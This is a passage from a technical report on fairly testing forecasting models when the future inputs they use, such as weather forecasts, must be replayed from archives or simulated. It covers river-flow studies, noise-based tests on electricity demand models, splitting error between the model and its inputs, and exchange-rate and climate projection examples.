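| Median KGE | 0.78 (LSTM 0.75) | Relative to the LSTM only: better at all seven leads |
| Average precision for high flows | Not reported | 0.348 (LSTM 0.326) |

"Better" here means a statistically significant improvement. *Average precision* measures how well the ensemble identifies the days with the highest 10% of flows. Random guessing would score about 0.1 and perfect warnings would score 1. Both models are therefore much better than chance but far from reliable.

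With observed weather, the scores hardly changed from the day of issue to day seven, as expected in an observed-input test.

The second phase is a real-time test in most respects, but it doesn't reveal the real-time gap, because Wang and colleagues report the NSE and KGE only as skill relative to the LSTM:

skill = (NSE of the model − NSE of the LSTM) / (1 − NSE of the LSTM)

A skill of 0.1 could mean a score of 0.73 against 0.70, or 0.37 against 0.30. Even with the absolute scores, the first phase would need rescoring on 2000–2005 to match the dates. The history also departs slightly from real time because it uses Daymet, a gridded record of station weather, up to the day of issue. An operator would need another source for the latest days.

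The relative scores show HydroDiffusion's advantage over the LSTM shrinking with lead time. By most measures, it beat the LSTM in about 60–70% of catchments at one day and in 45–56% at four days. Both models receive the same rain forecasts, and as the errors in those forecasts grow, they outweigh the difference between the models. Wang and colleagues ask whether some of the remaining advantage is a chance match between one model's errors and those in the weather forecasts. They also found that skill fell with lead time in the Appalachians and the Pacific Northwest, although it had been steady there with observed weather. They suspect two causes: the reforecasts' coarse grid, which blurs rain over mountains, and the mismatch with the finer weather data used in training.

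### Google's flood model

*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) evaluates version 2 of the global river forecasting system behind Google's public FloodHub site, at 1,222 gauges for 2016–2023. Like RiverFormer, the model uses the first day of each weather forecast run as past weather, and the forecast at the matching lead time for each future day. Version 2 adds GraphCast forecasts to the HRES forecasts used in version 1, and was trained on 15,923 gauges instead of 5,680.

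| Version 2 | Day 0, gauge used in training | Day 7, gauge used in training | Day 7, gauge left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without GraphCast | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| With GraphCast | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

GraphCast raises the median NSE by 0.05 on the day of issue and by 0.14 a week ahead. This fits the error formula, since better weather forecasts should help most where weather errors dominate.

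Cohen and colleagues' main claim is that version 2 extends the reliable lead time by six days at gauges used in training and by one day elsewhere, relative to version 1's estimate for the day of issue. They compared the two versions gauge by gauge with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences in NSE, and looked for the longest lead at which version 2 was not significantly worse. At trained gauges, a six-day forecast from version 2 is therefore about as accurate as version 1's estimate of today's flow. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove equality, though with more than a thousand gauges the test would probably have detected a consistent loss.

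The six-day result uses the version with GraphCast, and it may be too favourable. Cohen and colleagues refer readers to MultiMet for the historical weather inputs. If their test used the same GraphCast forecasts, GraphCast had been trained on the days it was forecasting in six of the test's eight years. The eastward shift would have made the result look worse, so the net effect is unclear. Scoring 2022 and 2023 separately would settle most of the question.

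The model's training also breaks the real-time rule. For the 2020 test, Cohen and colleagues left out 2019 to 2021 and trained on all other years, including 2022 and 2023. This keeps the test floods out of the training data, but Ozer and colleagues point out that a model trained on later years may already reflect changes such as a new dam. The effect is probably small for most rivers, and RiverFormer avoids it by training only on years before the test.

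The improvement over version 1 has several causes. One of the two journal referees for *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* asked whether version 2 had trained on some test gauges that were new to version 1, which would make the comparison uneven. Konold and Schulz, in *Comment on egusphere-2026-2283*, also posted in the public review, add that GraphCast smooths its forecasts at long leads. The reviewed paper finds that GraphCast improves the timing of flows but reduces their variability. A model that smooths peaks can achieve a higher NSE over all days and still underestimate floods, and the paper reports no scores for flood peaks.

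### Stitched leads

Rerunning past forecasts with archived weather forecasts can still overstate accuracy if the input for every future day is a forecast made only one day ahead. This happens when the analyst joins the first day of each forecast run into one continuous series, which is convenient to load and looks like an ordinary weather record. Taccari and colleagues' headline score for AIFL has this limitation at lead times beyond the first day.

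As a made-up example, suppose a small river's flow depends only on the same day's rain, the R² with observed rain is 0.80, and rain forecasts capture 70% of the variance one day ahead and 30% seven days ahead. The stitched series gives an R² of 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56 at every lead, but the true value at seven days is 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24. A score that stays level as the lead grows can therefore mean that the test used stitched forecasts or observed weather. Joining the first days of forecasts is sound only for the days before a forecast is issued, which is how RiverFormer and Google's model use it.

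### Short archives

The HRES forecasts in MultiMet cover less than nine years. A gauge has a flood at or above the 20-year level once every 20 years on average, so an archive of that length would be expected to contain about 0.4 such floods per gauge. Testers therefore pool gauges, but gauges flooded by the same storm don't count as independent evidence.

In the one-year comparison by Ozer and colleagues, the number of observed flood days fell from 6,718 at the 1.5-year level to 92 at the 20-year level, leaving much less evidence about how well the models detect rare floods. RiverFormer detected floods best at the 1.5- and 2-year levels, while RiverMamba, a model designed for floods, led at 5 and 10 years, and GloFAS led at 20. RiverMamba and GloFAS had an advantage, because the GloFAS figures come from its reanalysis and RiverMamba takes flows from that reanalysis as an input. Ozer and colleagues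 therefore treat both as reference points, not as rival real-time forecasts.

### Gaps filled with reanalysis

When an archive starts late or has missing days, the easiest fix is to fill the gaps with reanalysis. In the test period, this makes part of the replay an observed-input test, even though the data file looks no different. Testers should count the filled values by lead time and year, then drop the affected dates for every model or use an older forecast run instead.

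Filling gaps in the training years, however, gives the test no future information. RiverFormer and Google's model both fill them with ERA5-Land, a finer version of ERA5 for land surfaces. Cohen and colleagues used it in place of HRES before about 2012 and GraphCast before about 2016, so they could train on flow records back to 1980. They assume it resembles the real forecasts because HRES shares its physical model with ERA5 and GraphCast was trained on ERA5.

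Two comments in the public review challenged this assumption. On 28 May 2026 the referee Wenzhong Li wrote that the paper gives no evidence for it, and proposed comparing the two kinds of data, or the model's scores with each, for years that have both. On 15 June Konold and Schulz made a similar request and cited their own work on 451 catchments, where the median NSE fell from 0.58 to 0.33 when models switched from reanalysis to HRES forecasts. They added that ECMWF keeps upgrading HRES while ERA5's model stays fixed, so the two may become less alike over time.

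The objection is reasonable, but it has much more to do with how good the model is than with whether the test is fair. Google tests its model with real forecasts as inputs, so training on a poor substitute would tend to lower the scores. The fall from 0.58 to 0.33 probably exaggerates the harm, since Google's model is also trained on real forecasts in the later years. RiverFormer provides some evidence for filling. Real HRES forecasts covered less than a tenth of its training period. When Ozer and colleagues drew half of each training batch from the HRES years, the median NSE in the validation year fell from 0.650 to 0.634, and with only HRES years it fell to 0.605. They suspect that training on fewer kinds of weather hurt the model more than realistic inputs helped it. Another option is to fine-tune on archived forecasts after training on the long record.

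Google's team had not replied in the public discussion of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* by 3 November 2026. Outside researchers could make part of the comparison, since MultiMet includes both ERA5-Land and HRES for the same gauges from 2016 onwards.

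## Simulating input errors when no archive exists

Many inputs have no archived forecasts to replay. A shop may keep its sales records but not last year's forecasts of customer numbers, and most weather forecast archives and reforecasts start too late to cover a flood from 1975. The analyst then has to simulate the forecasts the model would have received. The table lists four ways to do this, roughly from the most realistic to the least.

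| Method | What it needs | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the input from its own past | The input's history | Leaves out what a specialist forecaster would know |
| Apply errors from other forecasts | Forecasts saved for another period or place | The errors may not suit the conditions of the day |
| Add random noise of a published size | Error statistics for similar forecasts | The result depends on the assumed pattern of the noise |
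| Use weather from past years | A long weather record | Contains no information about the coming days |

Even a few months of real forecasts are useful for checking the simulation. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* had only 208 days. An analyst with an archive of that length can run the model on both the real and the simulated forecasts for those days, then adjust the simulation until the model's error is similar with both.

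### Forecasting the inputs yourself

At each issue time, the analyst fits a model to the input's past values, uses it to forecast the input, and runs the main model on that forecast. The test uses no future values, so it is a true real-time test for a forecaster who has no better source. A power company, however, would buy a weather forecast based on satellite and balloon measurements from around the world. A statistical forecast based on one weather station's past is usually much worse, so the test would overstate how much accuracy the company loses in real time.

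In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) had five pretrained forecasting models predict electricity demand from temperature, wind turbine output from wind speed, and shop sales from customer numbers. Each model first forecast the input and the target together from their histories. It then forecast the target again, treating the median of its own input forecast as the known input. Choi and colleagues point out that this second stage "receives no new observations", so it has no more information about the future than the first.

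The table shows the results for Google's TimesFM-3. The loss is a scaled error for the whole forecast distribution, and lower is better. Coverage is the share of observed values inside the model's 80% interval, so it should be 80%.

| Future input supplied | Demand: loss, coverage | Wind power: loss, coverage | Sales: loss, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.954, 71% | 0.807, 72% | 0.490, 83% |
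| The model's median forecast | 0.996, 53% | 0.931, 26% | 0.545, 37% |
| 100 paths sampled from its forecast | 0.953, 67% | 0.799, 73% | 0.497, 78% |
| Observed values | 0.648, 80% | 0.150, 82% | 0.149, 78% |

A single median path left out the uncertainty in the predicted wind, so the model's intervals became far too narrow. The loss rose and coverage fell for all five models on all three tasks. Sampling 100 paths, running the model on each and pooling the results recovered most of the lost coverage. An analyst who simulates inputs for a model that gives intervals should therefore supply many paths. The median path slightly improved the average error for wind power, from 244 to 239 for TimesFM-3, so someone who checked only that score would not have seen that the intervals had become worse.

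The last row is an observed-input test. For wind power, its loss is less than a fifth of the model's loss without future wind speeds. The real-time loss with a weather service's wind forecasts would fall somewhere between the two, but self-made forecasts can't show where.

### Reusing past errors

If a weather service's forecasts survive only for 2022–2025 but the test covers 2005–2010, the analyst can collect the input errors (observed minus forecast) from the later years and subtract them from the earlier observations to simulate the missing forecasts. Each draw should take the complete sequence of errors from one issue time, from day one to day seven. This preserves the errors' bias, their growth with lead time and the correlation between one day's error and the next, without any formula.

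The errors may come from a better forecasting system than the one in use in 2005. They are also unrelated to the weather they are applied to. Errors from a calm week make a storm look too predictable, and subtracting a rain error from a dry day's total can give negative rainfall.

*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares four ways of generating possible paths of a data centre's electricity demand. The forecast errors at consecutive steps had correlations of 0.84 to 0.90. The study used the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, to measure how well the peaks and largest upward jumps in the simulated paths matched the observed ones.

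| Method | Distance for the peak | Distance for the largest jump |
|---|---|---|
| Draw each step separately | 0.52–0.66 | 0.70–0.88 |
| Gaussian copula (one fixed correlation pattern) | 0.14–0.16 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Schaake shuffle | 0.08–0.09 | 0.07–0.13 |

The fourth method, adding past errors unchanged, reproduced jumps and peaks at 5- and 15-minute resolution but did not account for how uncertain the forecast was at the time. The *Schaake shuffle* corrects this by drawing values from the current forecast's range, then ordering them to follow the rises and falls of a past sequence. A simpler correction for simulated inputs is to divide each past error by the typical error for its season and lead time, then multiply the result by the typical error for the day being simulated.

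For forecasts of up to two weeks, *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* draws the errors from past years. A simulated forecast for 10–24 December might use the weather of the same dates in 2010. The error grows along the logistic curve, so the forecast stays close to the actual weather at first and loses nearly all its value by the end. The method also adjusts the errors so that the forecast changes from day to day much as the weather did in 2010.

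### Adding noise of a published size

If no forecasts survive, the analyst can take the size of the errors from published scores. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026), which presents a system that gives weekly advice to maize growers, tests it this way on 11 past seasons at two sites in South Asia. The simulated forecast for the next seven days is the observed weather plus noise. The standard deviation of the temperature noise at lead h is

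0.93 × h^0.36 °C

which is 0.93 °C on the first day and 1.87 °C on the seventh. The two constants come from the published scores of an AI weather model. A day also switches between wet and dry with a probability that rises from 5% at one day to about 20% at seven. When that happens, the temperature shifts by 0.3–0.8 °C and the sunshine changes too, since a forecast that wrongly predicts rain usually predicts a cooler, duller day as well.

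The rain formula needs a correction before use. It scales the simulated rain by the observed rain, so a dry day that switches to wet still gets no rain. As a result, the simulated forecasts can miss a real storm but never include a false one. Drawing the amount for such days from past rainy days would fix this.

A published score may also greatly overstate forecast accuracy at a particular place. At Danner and de Meer's Colorado site, the typical day-ahead temperature error was more than four times the standard deviation used here, mostly because of bias.

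### Using past years' weather

After the seventh day, *Agri-SCHOLAR* fills the rest of the season with the observed weather of one similar past year. It chooses the year by sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific and recent rain and heat. For a 2015 season it considers only 1980–2014, so the test uses no later weather.

The weather from one past year is a poor forecast, even if that year was typical. If it is unrelated to the current year's weather, its mean squared error is twice the variance of the input. The average of 18 years, the number in Saint-Fleur and colleagues' climatological ensemble, has a mean squared error of 1 + 1/18 = 1.06 times the variance. Averaging the rain would give drizzle every day, so it is better to run the river model once with each year's weather and average the flows.

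Using past years' weather as input makes the model look less accurate at leads of two or three days than it would be in service, because the test leaves out the information a weather forecast would provide. At leads of several weeks, weather forecasts have little skill, so the estimated error is about right.

### How noise changes the ranking of electricity models

Kaljevic and colleagues added noise to the observed future inputs of their day-ahead electricity demand models. For each input, they fitted an ARIMA model, which forecasts a series from its own recent values and errors, and measured the standard deviation σ of its forecast errors over six months. They then added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation λσ to every hour of the input, so λ = 0 is a test with observed inputs. The table gives the mean absolute errors of their fine-tuned version of Chronos-2 and of TimesNet,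 a neural network that detects repeating cycles in the data.

| Data set | Model | No future inputs | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | Chronos-2 | 464 | 230 | 267 | 337 | 986 |
| New England | TimesNet | 567 | 264 | 273 | 301 | 707 |
| North American utility | Chronos-2 | 63.2 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 59.3 | 130.5 |
| North American utility | TimesNet | 72.5 | 51.3 | 53.1 | 56.8 | 122.5 |
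| California | Chronos-2 | 567 | 479 | 523 | 590 | 866 |
| California | TimesNet | 698 | 549 | 555 | 572 | 846 |

Chronos-2 is more accurate than TimesNet at λ = 0 and 0.5, but TimesNet is more accurate at λ = 1 on all three data sets. At λ = 5, both are less accurate than Chronos-2 run without future inputs. In California, Chronos-2 is more accurate without them even at λ = 1.

The choice between the models therefore depends on which λ corresponds to a real weather forecast. Linear interpolation between the tested values puts the change in ranking at λ ≈ 0.57 in New England, 0.76 for the utility and 0.82 in California. The experiment doesn't show on which side of these points a real forecast falls. Kaljevic and colleagues don't state the lead time of the ARIMA forecasts. Their σ may be much smaller than the error of a day-ahead forecast if the lead time was one hour, or larger if it was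 several days. The New England test is also incomplete, because the grid operator's own demand forecast received no noise.

The models had learned from exact inputs, since Kaljevic and colleagues added noise only when forecasting. Choi and colleagues show how this can hurt accuracy, using an artificial example in which they replaced the future input with an unrelated series. Chronos-2 had a mean absolute error of 0.80 when it ignored the input, and also when the input's past values were just as useless. When the past values were reliable, the error was 1.26, because the model had learned from them to rely on the input.

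### Why independent noise is a weak stand-in

Kaljevic and colleagues chose independent noise as a simple baseline and acknowledge that real errors may persist over time, be biased and be non-Gaussian. A weather forecast that is two degrees too warm at noon is usually too warm at one o'clock as well, but with independent noise the one o'clock forecast is equally likely to be too warm or too cold.

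This matters because independent errors cancel when the model combines several hours. The table compares independent hourly temperature errors with errors that follow a first-order autoregression with a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive hours. In both cases, each hourly error has a standard deviation of σ.

| Quantity | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the 24-hour average | 0.20σ | 0.71σ |
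| Error in the change from one hour to the next | 1.41σ | 0.45σ |

If σ is 1.5 degrees and demand rises by 300 megawatts per degree, the error in the day's average demand is about 92 megawatts with independent noise and 320 with persistent noise, even though the hourly errors are the same size. Independent noise therefore makes a model that smooths over the day look more robust than it is. This may explain part of TimesNet's robustness. Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that its focus on regular cycles helps it filter out random disturbances, but they didn't test this. Noise that made the whole day look warmer would be harder to filter out.

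Independent noise can also exaggerate the damage. Le Roux-Tardif (2026), in *Price Information Is Not Enough*, simulated a battery that buys electricity in cheap hours and sells it in expensive ones, using 939 days of French prices. The study scored revenue on a scale where 0% is the revenue from knowing only the average price for each month and hour, and 100% is the revenue from knowing every price exactly. With independent noise of €40 per megawatt-hour added to the true prices, a trader who treated the noisy prices as exact scored −121%. The battery's profit depends mainly on the order of the hours from cheapest to most expensive, which independent noise scrambles. An error that raised all the evening prices together would leave much of that order intact. Le Roux-Tardif describes the noise as a designed experiment, not a model of real forecast errors.

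Zero-mean noise also leaves out bias, which averaging does not remove. The American temperature forecasts that Sangrody and colleagues collected were on average 1.7 to 2.0 degrees too warm at every lead time from one to six days. Noise with the same σ at every hour does not grow with lead time, as real forecast errors do. For solar power, it also adds errors at night, when output is known to be zero.

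### A recipe for correlated, lead-dependent noise

The building blocks are standard in energy research. *Uncertainty-Aware Flexibility of Buildings* (2025) treats a first-order autoregression as a good approximation of weather forecast errors. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) combines one with a standard deviation that increases along the horizon. The following steps add a bias:

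1. Find the bias b(h) and standard deviation s(h) of the input error at each lead h. If the source gives only the RMSE and the bias, s² = RMSE² − b². If it gives only the MAE and the bias is small, s is about 1.25 times the MAE.
2. Choose the correlation φ between errors at neighbouring leads, from a short archive if possible. Otherwise, try several values, such as 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and report all the results.
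3. Draw independent standard Gaussian numbers e(1), e(2), and so on.
4. Set z(1) = e(1), then z(h) = φ·z(h−1) + √(1 − φ²)·e(h). Each z has a standard deviation of 1.
5. Compute the input error u(h) = b(h) + s(h)·z(h) and subtract it from the observed value.
6. Repeat with new random numbers, at least 50 times for each issue time, and average the scores.

The example below uses φ = 0.8, so √(1 − φ²) = 0.6. The forecasts are half a degree too cold on average, so b is 0.5 at every lead. The values of s come from the *Agri-SCHOLAR* formula and are rounded.

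| Day | s | e | z | Input error u | Observed (°C) | Simulated forecast (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.6 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.9 | 9 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.67 | 1.4 | 7 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 2.1 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 1.7 | −0.2 | 0.74 | 1.8 | 8 | 6.2 |

On the second day, for example, z is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.14, and u is 0.5 + 1.2 × 1.14 = 1.9. The random numbers change sign three times, but the forecast is too cold on all five days, as often happens when a real forecast of a cold spell is wrong.

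At long leads, simply adding noise makes the simulated forecasts vary too much. Suppose that temperature has a standard deviation σx of 4 degrees around its seasonal average c, and that the unbiased forecast error s is 2.4 degrees. Observations plus independent noise have a standard deviation of √(16 + 5.76) = 4.7 degrees, so the model receives heatwaves more extreme than any real ones. The best possible forecast varies less than the weather, with a standard deviation of √(16 − 5.76) = 3.2 degrees. To imitate it, the analyst can first compute k = 1 − s²/σx², which is 0.64 here, and then use

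x̂ = c + k·(x − c) + √k·s·z

The error still has a standard deviation of 2.4 degrees. This correction hardly matters for a linear model scored by squared error, but it matters for models with thresholds, such as those that predict floods or air-conditioning demand. A single weather model run varies about as much as the weather itself, so for an input from such a run the analyst can replace k with r = 1 − s²/(2σx²) and √k·s with σx·√(1 − r²).

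Some users revise their decisions with every new forecast. A battery operator may plan Thursday's charging on Monday, then change the plan on Tuesday and Wednesday. If the analyst draws new errors for each issue time, the forecast for Thursday jumps back and forth. *Energy system device sizing under closed-loop operation with imperfect forecasts* (2026) avoids this by simulating the updates to a forecast instead of its errors. The error three days ahead is the sum of the three updates still to come. If the updates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the standard deviation of the error is 1.7 degrees at three days, 1.4 at two and 1 at one. The forecasts are unbiased, except that cutting off impossible values can introduce some bias. The study doesn't fit the sizes of the updates to real forecasts.

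### Rain noise and rare floods

Rain needs a different kind of noise, because it is often zero and never negative. Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues (2026), in *Hapi*, tested one kind on a neural network that forecasts river flow across the contiguous United States on a grid of about five kilometres. Their main test used ERA5-Land weather for the forecast period in 2024. To see how much this helped, they multiplied the rain on the second and third days by

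e^(σε)

where ε is Gaussian noise that varies smoothly from place to place and has a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next. They left the first day's rain unchanged.

They scored the flood forecasts with *F1*, which counts hits (H), false alarms (F) and missed floods (M):

F1 = 2H / (2H + F + M)

A perfect forecaster scores 1. A forecaster with 10 hits, 5 false alarms and 15 misses scores 20/40 = 0.5. A 100-year flood is a flow with a 1% chance of being reached in any year.

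| Score | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE, two days ahead | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| F1 for 1.5-year floods, two days ahead | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| F1 for 100-year floods, two days ahead | 0.269 | 0.254 | 0.168 | 0.039 |
| NSE, three days ahead | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| F1 for 100-year floods, three days ahead | 0.208 | 0.193 | 0.110 | 0.021 |

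At two days, the strongest noise lowered the NSE by only 0.003 but cut the F1 score for 100-year floods by about 85%. The NSE barely changed because Zhang and colleagues calculated it over all grid cells and days together, so most of the variance in its denominator comes from differences between large and small rivers. Even a crude forecast gets those differences right, and simply repeating the latest flow scored 0.985. The small fall in NSE still means that the squared error grew by about 30%.

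Unlike real rain errors, the noise leaves dry places dry, so it can't move a storm into the next valley or create one. It also makes the rain heavier on average, by 65% at the strongest noise (σ = 1), because the multiplier has a median of 1 but a mean of e^(σ²/2). Multiplying by e^(σε − σ²/2) instead would keep the average unchanged. With real forecasts, the loss of skill could therefore be smaller or larger, though forecasts of rare floods would probably still lose the most skill, because these floods depend on a few extreme values of rain.

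The same caution applies to *Exploring the Applicability and Reliability of Machine Learning tools in Streamflow Forecasting* (Lewkebandara, 2025), which changed the last three days of rain in 516 American basins by random amounts of up to 50%. An LSTM trained and tested on this rain still had an NSE above 0.7 in more than 55% of the basins. But the noise changed each day's rain by only 25% on average and never turned a wet day dry, whereas a real forecast can miss a storm.

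Zhang and colleagues say that their noise doesn't represent any particular weather forecasting system, and that judging Hapi's operational skill still requires archived weather forecasts. Caravan MultiMet includes ECMWF forecasts up to September 2024, which covers most of their test year, but Hapi would need the original gridded fields instead of catchment averages.

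## Separating the model's error from the inputs' error

An analyst who has archived or simulated forecasts of the inputs for the test period can run the same fitted model three times over the same dates to find how much of the error comes from the inputs. The errors below come from the earlier linear example, which had a slope of 2.

| Run | Future inputs | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| A | Observed values | 1 |
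| B | Values forecast at issue time | 2.6 |
| C | Long-run average | 5 |

Run A has only the model's own error. Run C represents a forecaster who knows nothing about the coming inputs except what is usual. Perfect input forecasts would therefore lower the MSE by C − A = 4, and the real ones lower it by C − B = 2.4. The share of the attainable gain that the forecaster keeps in real time is

(C − B) / (C − A) = 2.4 / 4 = 0.6

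If the input forecast is the best possible, this share equals ρ², the part of the input's variance that the forecast captures. The calculation needs squared errors, and using the RMSEs of the same runs (1, 1.61 and 2.24) would wrongly give 0.51.

An analyst with only NSE scores can compute the share as (B − C)/(A − C), because the variance of the target cancels. The Mica dam study described earlier in effect included all three runs. R² was 0.74 with observed weather, 0.24 with bias-corrected seasonal forecasts and 0.30 with average weather, so the share was −0.06/0.44 = −0.14. A negative share means the forecaster would have done better with average inputs. A share above 1 means run B beat run A, the reversal discussed earlier.

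For a river, run C should be the average of the flows from a climatological ensemble, not the flow from average rain. If refitting the model without the input gives a smaller error than run C, that error is the fairer baseline.

### A better model or better inputs

The share doesn't settle what to improve, because it leaves out the size of A. The cases below are invented.

| A | B | C | Share kept | What to work on |
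|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 5 | 0.60 | Input forecasts |
| 4 | 4.4 | 5 | 0.60 | The model |
| 1 | 1.2 | 5 | 0.95 | The model, if anything |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | −0.25 | Input forecasts; leave the input out meanwhile |

The top two rows have the same share, but perfect input forecasts would cut the error by 62% in one and by 9% in the other. Better inputs can remove at most B − A of the error, and a better model at most about A. Part of B − A may be mismatch loss, which retraining can recover without better input forecasts. The rest is information loss. The analyst should make the comparison separately at each lead time, because A usually changes little with the horizon while B rises towards C.

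### A river forecast up to 60 days ahead

*Enhancing hydrological hazard early warning* (Liu, Yang and Yang, 2026) measured this change for the upper Yangtze above the Shigu gauge, a cold, mountainous basin of about 220,000 square kilometres. A neural network corrected rain forecasts from the UK Met Office's 60-day reforecasts, a physical model of the basin converted them into flow, and a statistical step adjusted the flow using the model's recent errors. The table shows the NSE for 2009–2012. With observed rain and no adjustment, the physical model scored 0.91.

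| Version | Days 1–10 | Days 51–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rain forecasts | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Corrected rain forecasts | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Corrected rain, adjusted flow | 0.91 | 0.59 |

To split the error, Liu and colleagues made runs A and B and compared them with each other as well as with the river. The *model part* is the MSE of run A against observed flow. The *rain part* is the MSE of run B against run A, which is how far the wrong rain moved the forecast. Write ŷA and ŷB for the two forecasts. Since

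y − ŷB = (y − ŷA) + (ŷA − ŷB)

the total MSE of run B is the model part, plus the rain part, plus twice the average product of the two brackets. For the five invented floods at the start of the report, this gives 160 + 1,040 + 240 = 1,440. The last term is the covariance term of the error formula, and it was positive there because the two errors mostly pushed the forecast the same way. On the Yangtze the total was generally smaller than the sum of the parts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to rain errors that partly compensated for faults in the model.

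They report each part as a proportion of their sum. The model part was over 50% in the first week, then fell quickly and settled at about 15% after 30 days. With the flow adjustment, it fell below 50% after five days and settled at about 10% after 20. So improving the river model helps forecasts of a few days, but beyond that nearly all the remaining improvement has to come from better rain forecasts.

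The model's share of the total error can fall because the rain forecasts get worse, even if the model stays the same. If the model contributes 100 units of error, its share is 30% when the rain forecasts contribute 233 units and 15% when they contribute 567. Liu and colleagues compare their 15% with about 30% in another study and credit the quality of their river model, but worse rain forecasts could also explain the difference.

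The rain part may also understate the total input error. The study takes temperature, wind, humidity and sunshine from weather stations and describes no forecasts of them for the river model, so both runs appear to use observed values. In a basin with snow and glaciers, errors in the temperature forecast would also affect the river forecast.

Liu and colleagues did not make run C, so the value of the 60-day rain forecasts is unclear. The corrected forecasts still had a correlation above 0.66 with observed rain at 51–60 days. Nobody can predict individual wet days two months ahead, so most of this correlation probably comes from the cycle of wet summers and dry winters. A run with the usual rain for each date might have done almost as well.

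They also found that the error peaked every eight days of lead time. Their forecasts started eight days apart, so a single large flood always fell on the same few leads, such as days 3, 11 and 19. Anyone who splits the error by lead time should smooth over such a cycle before interpreting a peak.

### Models that fail with the right inputs

If run A is already worse than a simple benchmark, better input forecasts are unlikely to make the model beat that benchmark. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, applied this reasoning to three well-known models of the dollar's exchange rate. They supplied the realised values of the models' inputs, which included money supplies, national incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and trade balances, so poor input forecasts could not explain a failure.

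They refitted each model every month on the data up to that point and forecast one to twelve months ahead, from November 1976 to June 1981. The table gives the twelve-month RMSE, roughly in per cent, for a version that uses price levels instead of money supplies and incomes. They tried this version because the link between money and prices had become unreliable.

| Exchange rate | Random walk | Frenkel–Bilson | Dornbusch–Frankel | Hooper–Morton |
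|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Dollar against a basket | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The random walk was the most accurate in all twelve comparisons. A few of the many other versions tested did better for one currency at one horizon, usually by a small margin.

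The test rules out errors in the inputs as the cause of the models' failure but doesn't identify the actual cause. Meese and Rogoff list biased estimates, too little data, relations that shifted during the 1970s and wrong models as possible causes. Their companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, took the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research instead of estimating them from the short record. The models still did worse than a random walk at horizons under a year, so a lack of data was probably not the main problem. *Was it Real?*, a follow-up with data to 1984, found that the dollar models did somewhat less badly in the Reagan years.

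Exchange rates also show a limit of run A. Meese and Rogoff note that inputs such as interest rates may respond to the exchange rate. If a central bank raises rates because its currency has fallen, the observed interest rate contains information about the fall the model is supposed to predict. Run A then no longer isolates the model's error. Weather inputs don't have this problem, because the weather doesn't respond to the river or to electricity demand over the days a forecast covers.

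### When the observed-input score is the right one

Some forecasts are conditional on the inputs taking certain values. For example, a grid planner may want to know how high demand would go on a 38°C day without predicting that such a day will come. Run A is the right test of such a forecast, because the model shouldn't be penalised for errors in the weather forecast.

Climate projections are conditional in this way, because climate scientists can't be expected to foresee future emissions. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming observed through 2017. Each projection combined a climate model with assumptions about *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors.

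They first compared the projected and observed warming over time, which charges the projection for wrong assumptions about emissions. They then compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they express as the warming implied by a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of CO₂. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent on warming over time, and 14 were consistent once the comparison accounted for errors in the projected forcing.

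The best-known case is Scenario B from a 1988 paper by the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues, which overestimated warming by about 54%. Its forcing rose 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons. Per unit of forcing, the model was therefore about 21% too warm (1.54 / 1.27), which is within the uncertainty.

The higher count could partly reflect wider confidence intervals, since past forcing is uncertain. But Hausfather and colleagues also give skill scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. All five projections that became consistent also gained skill, though the average skill across all the projections didn't change.

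| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

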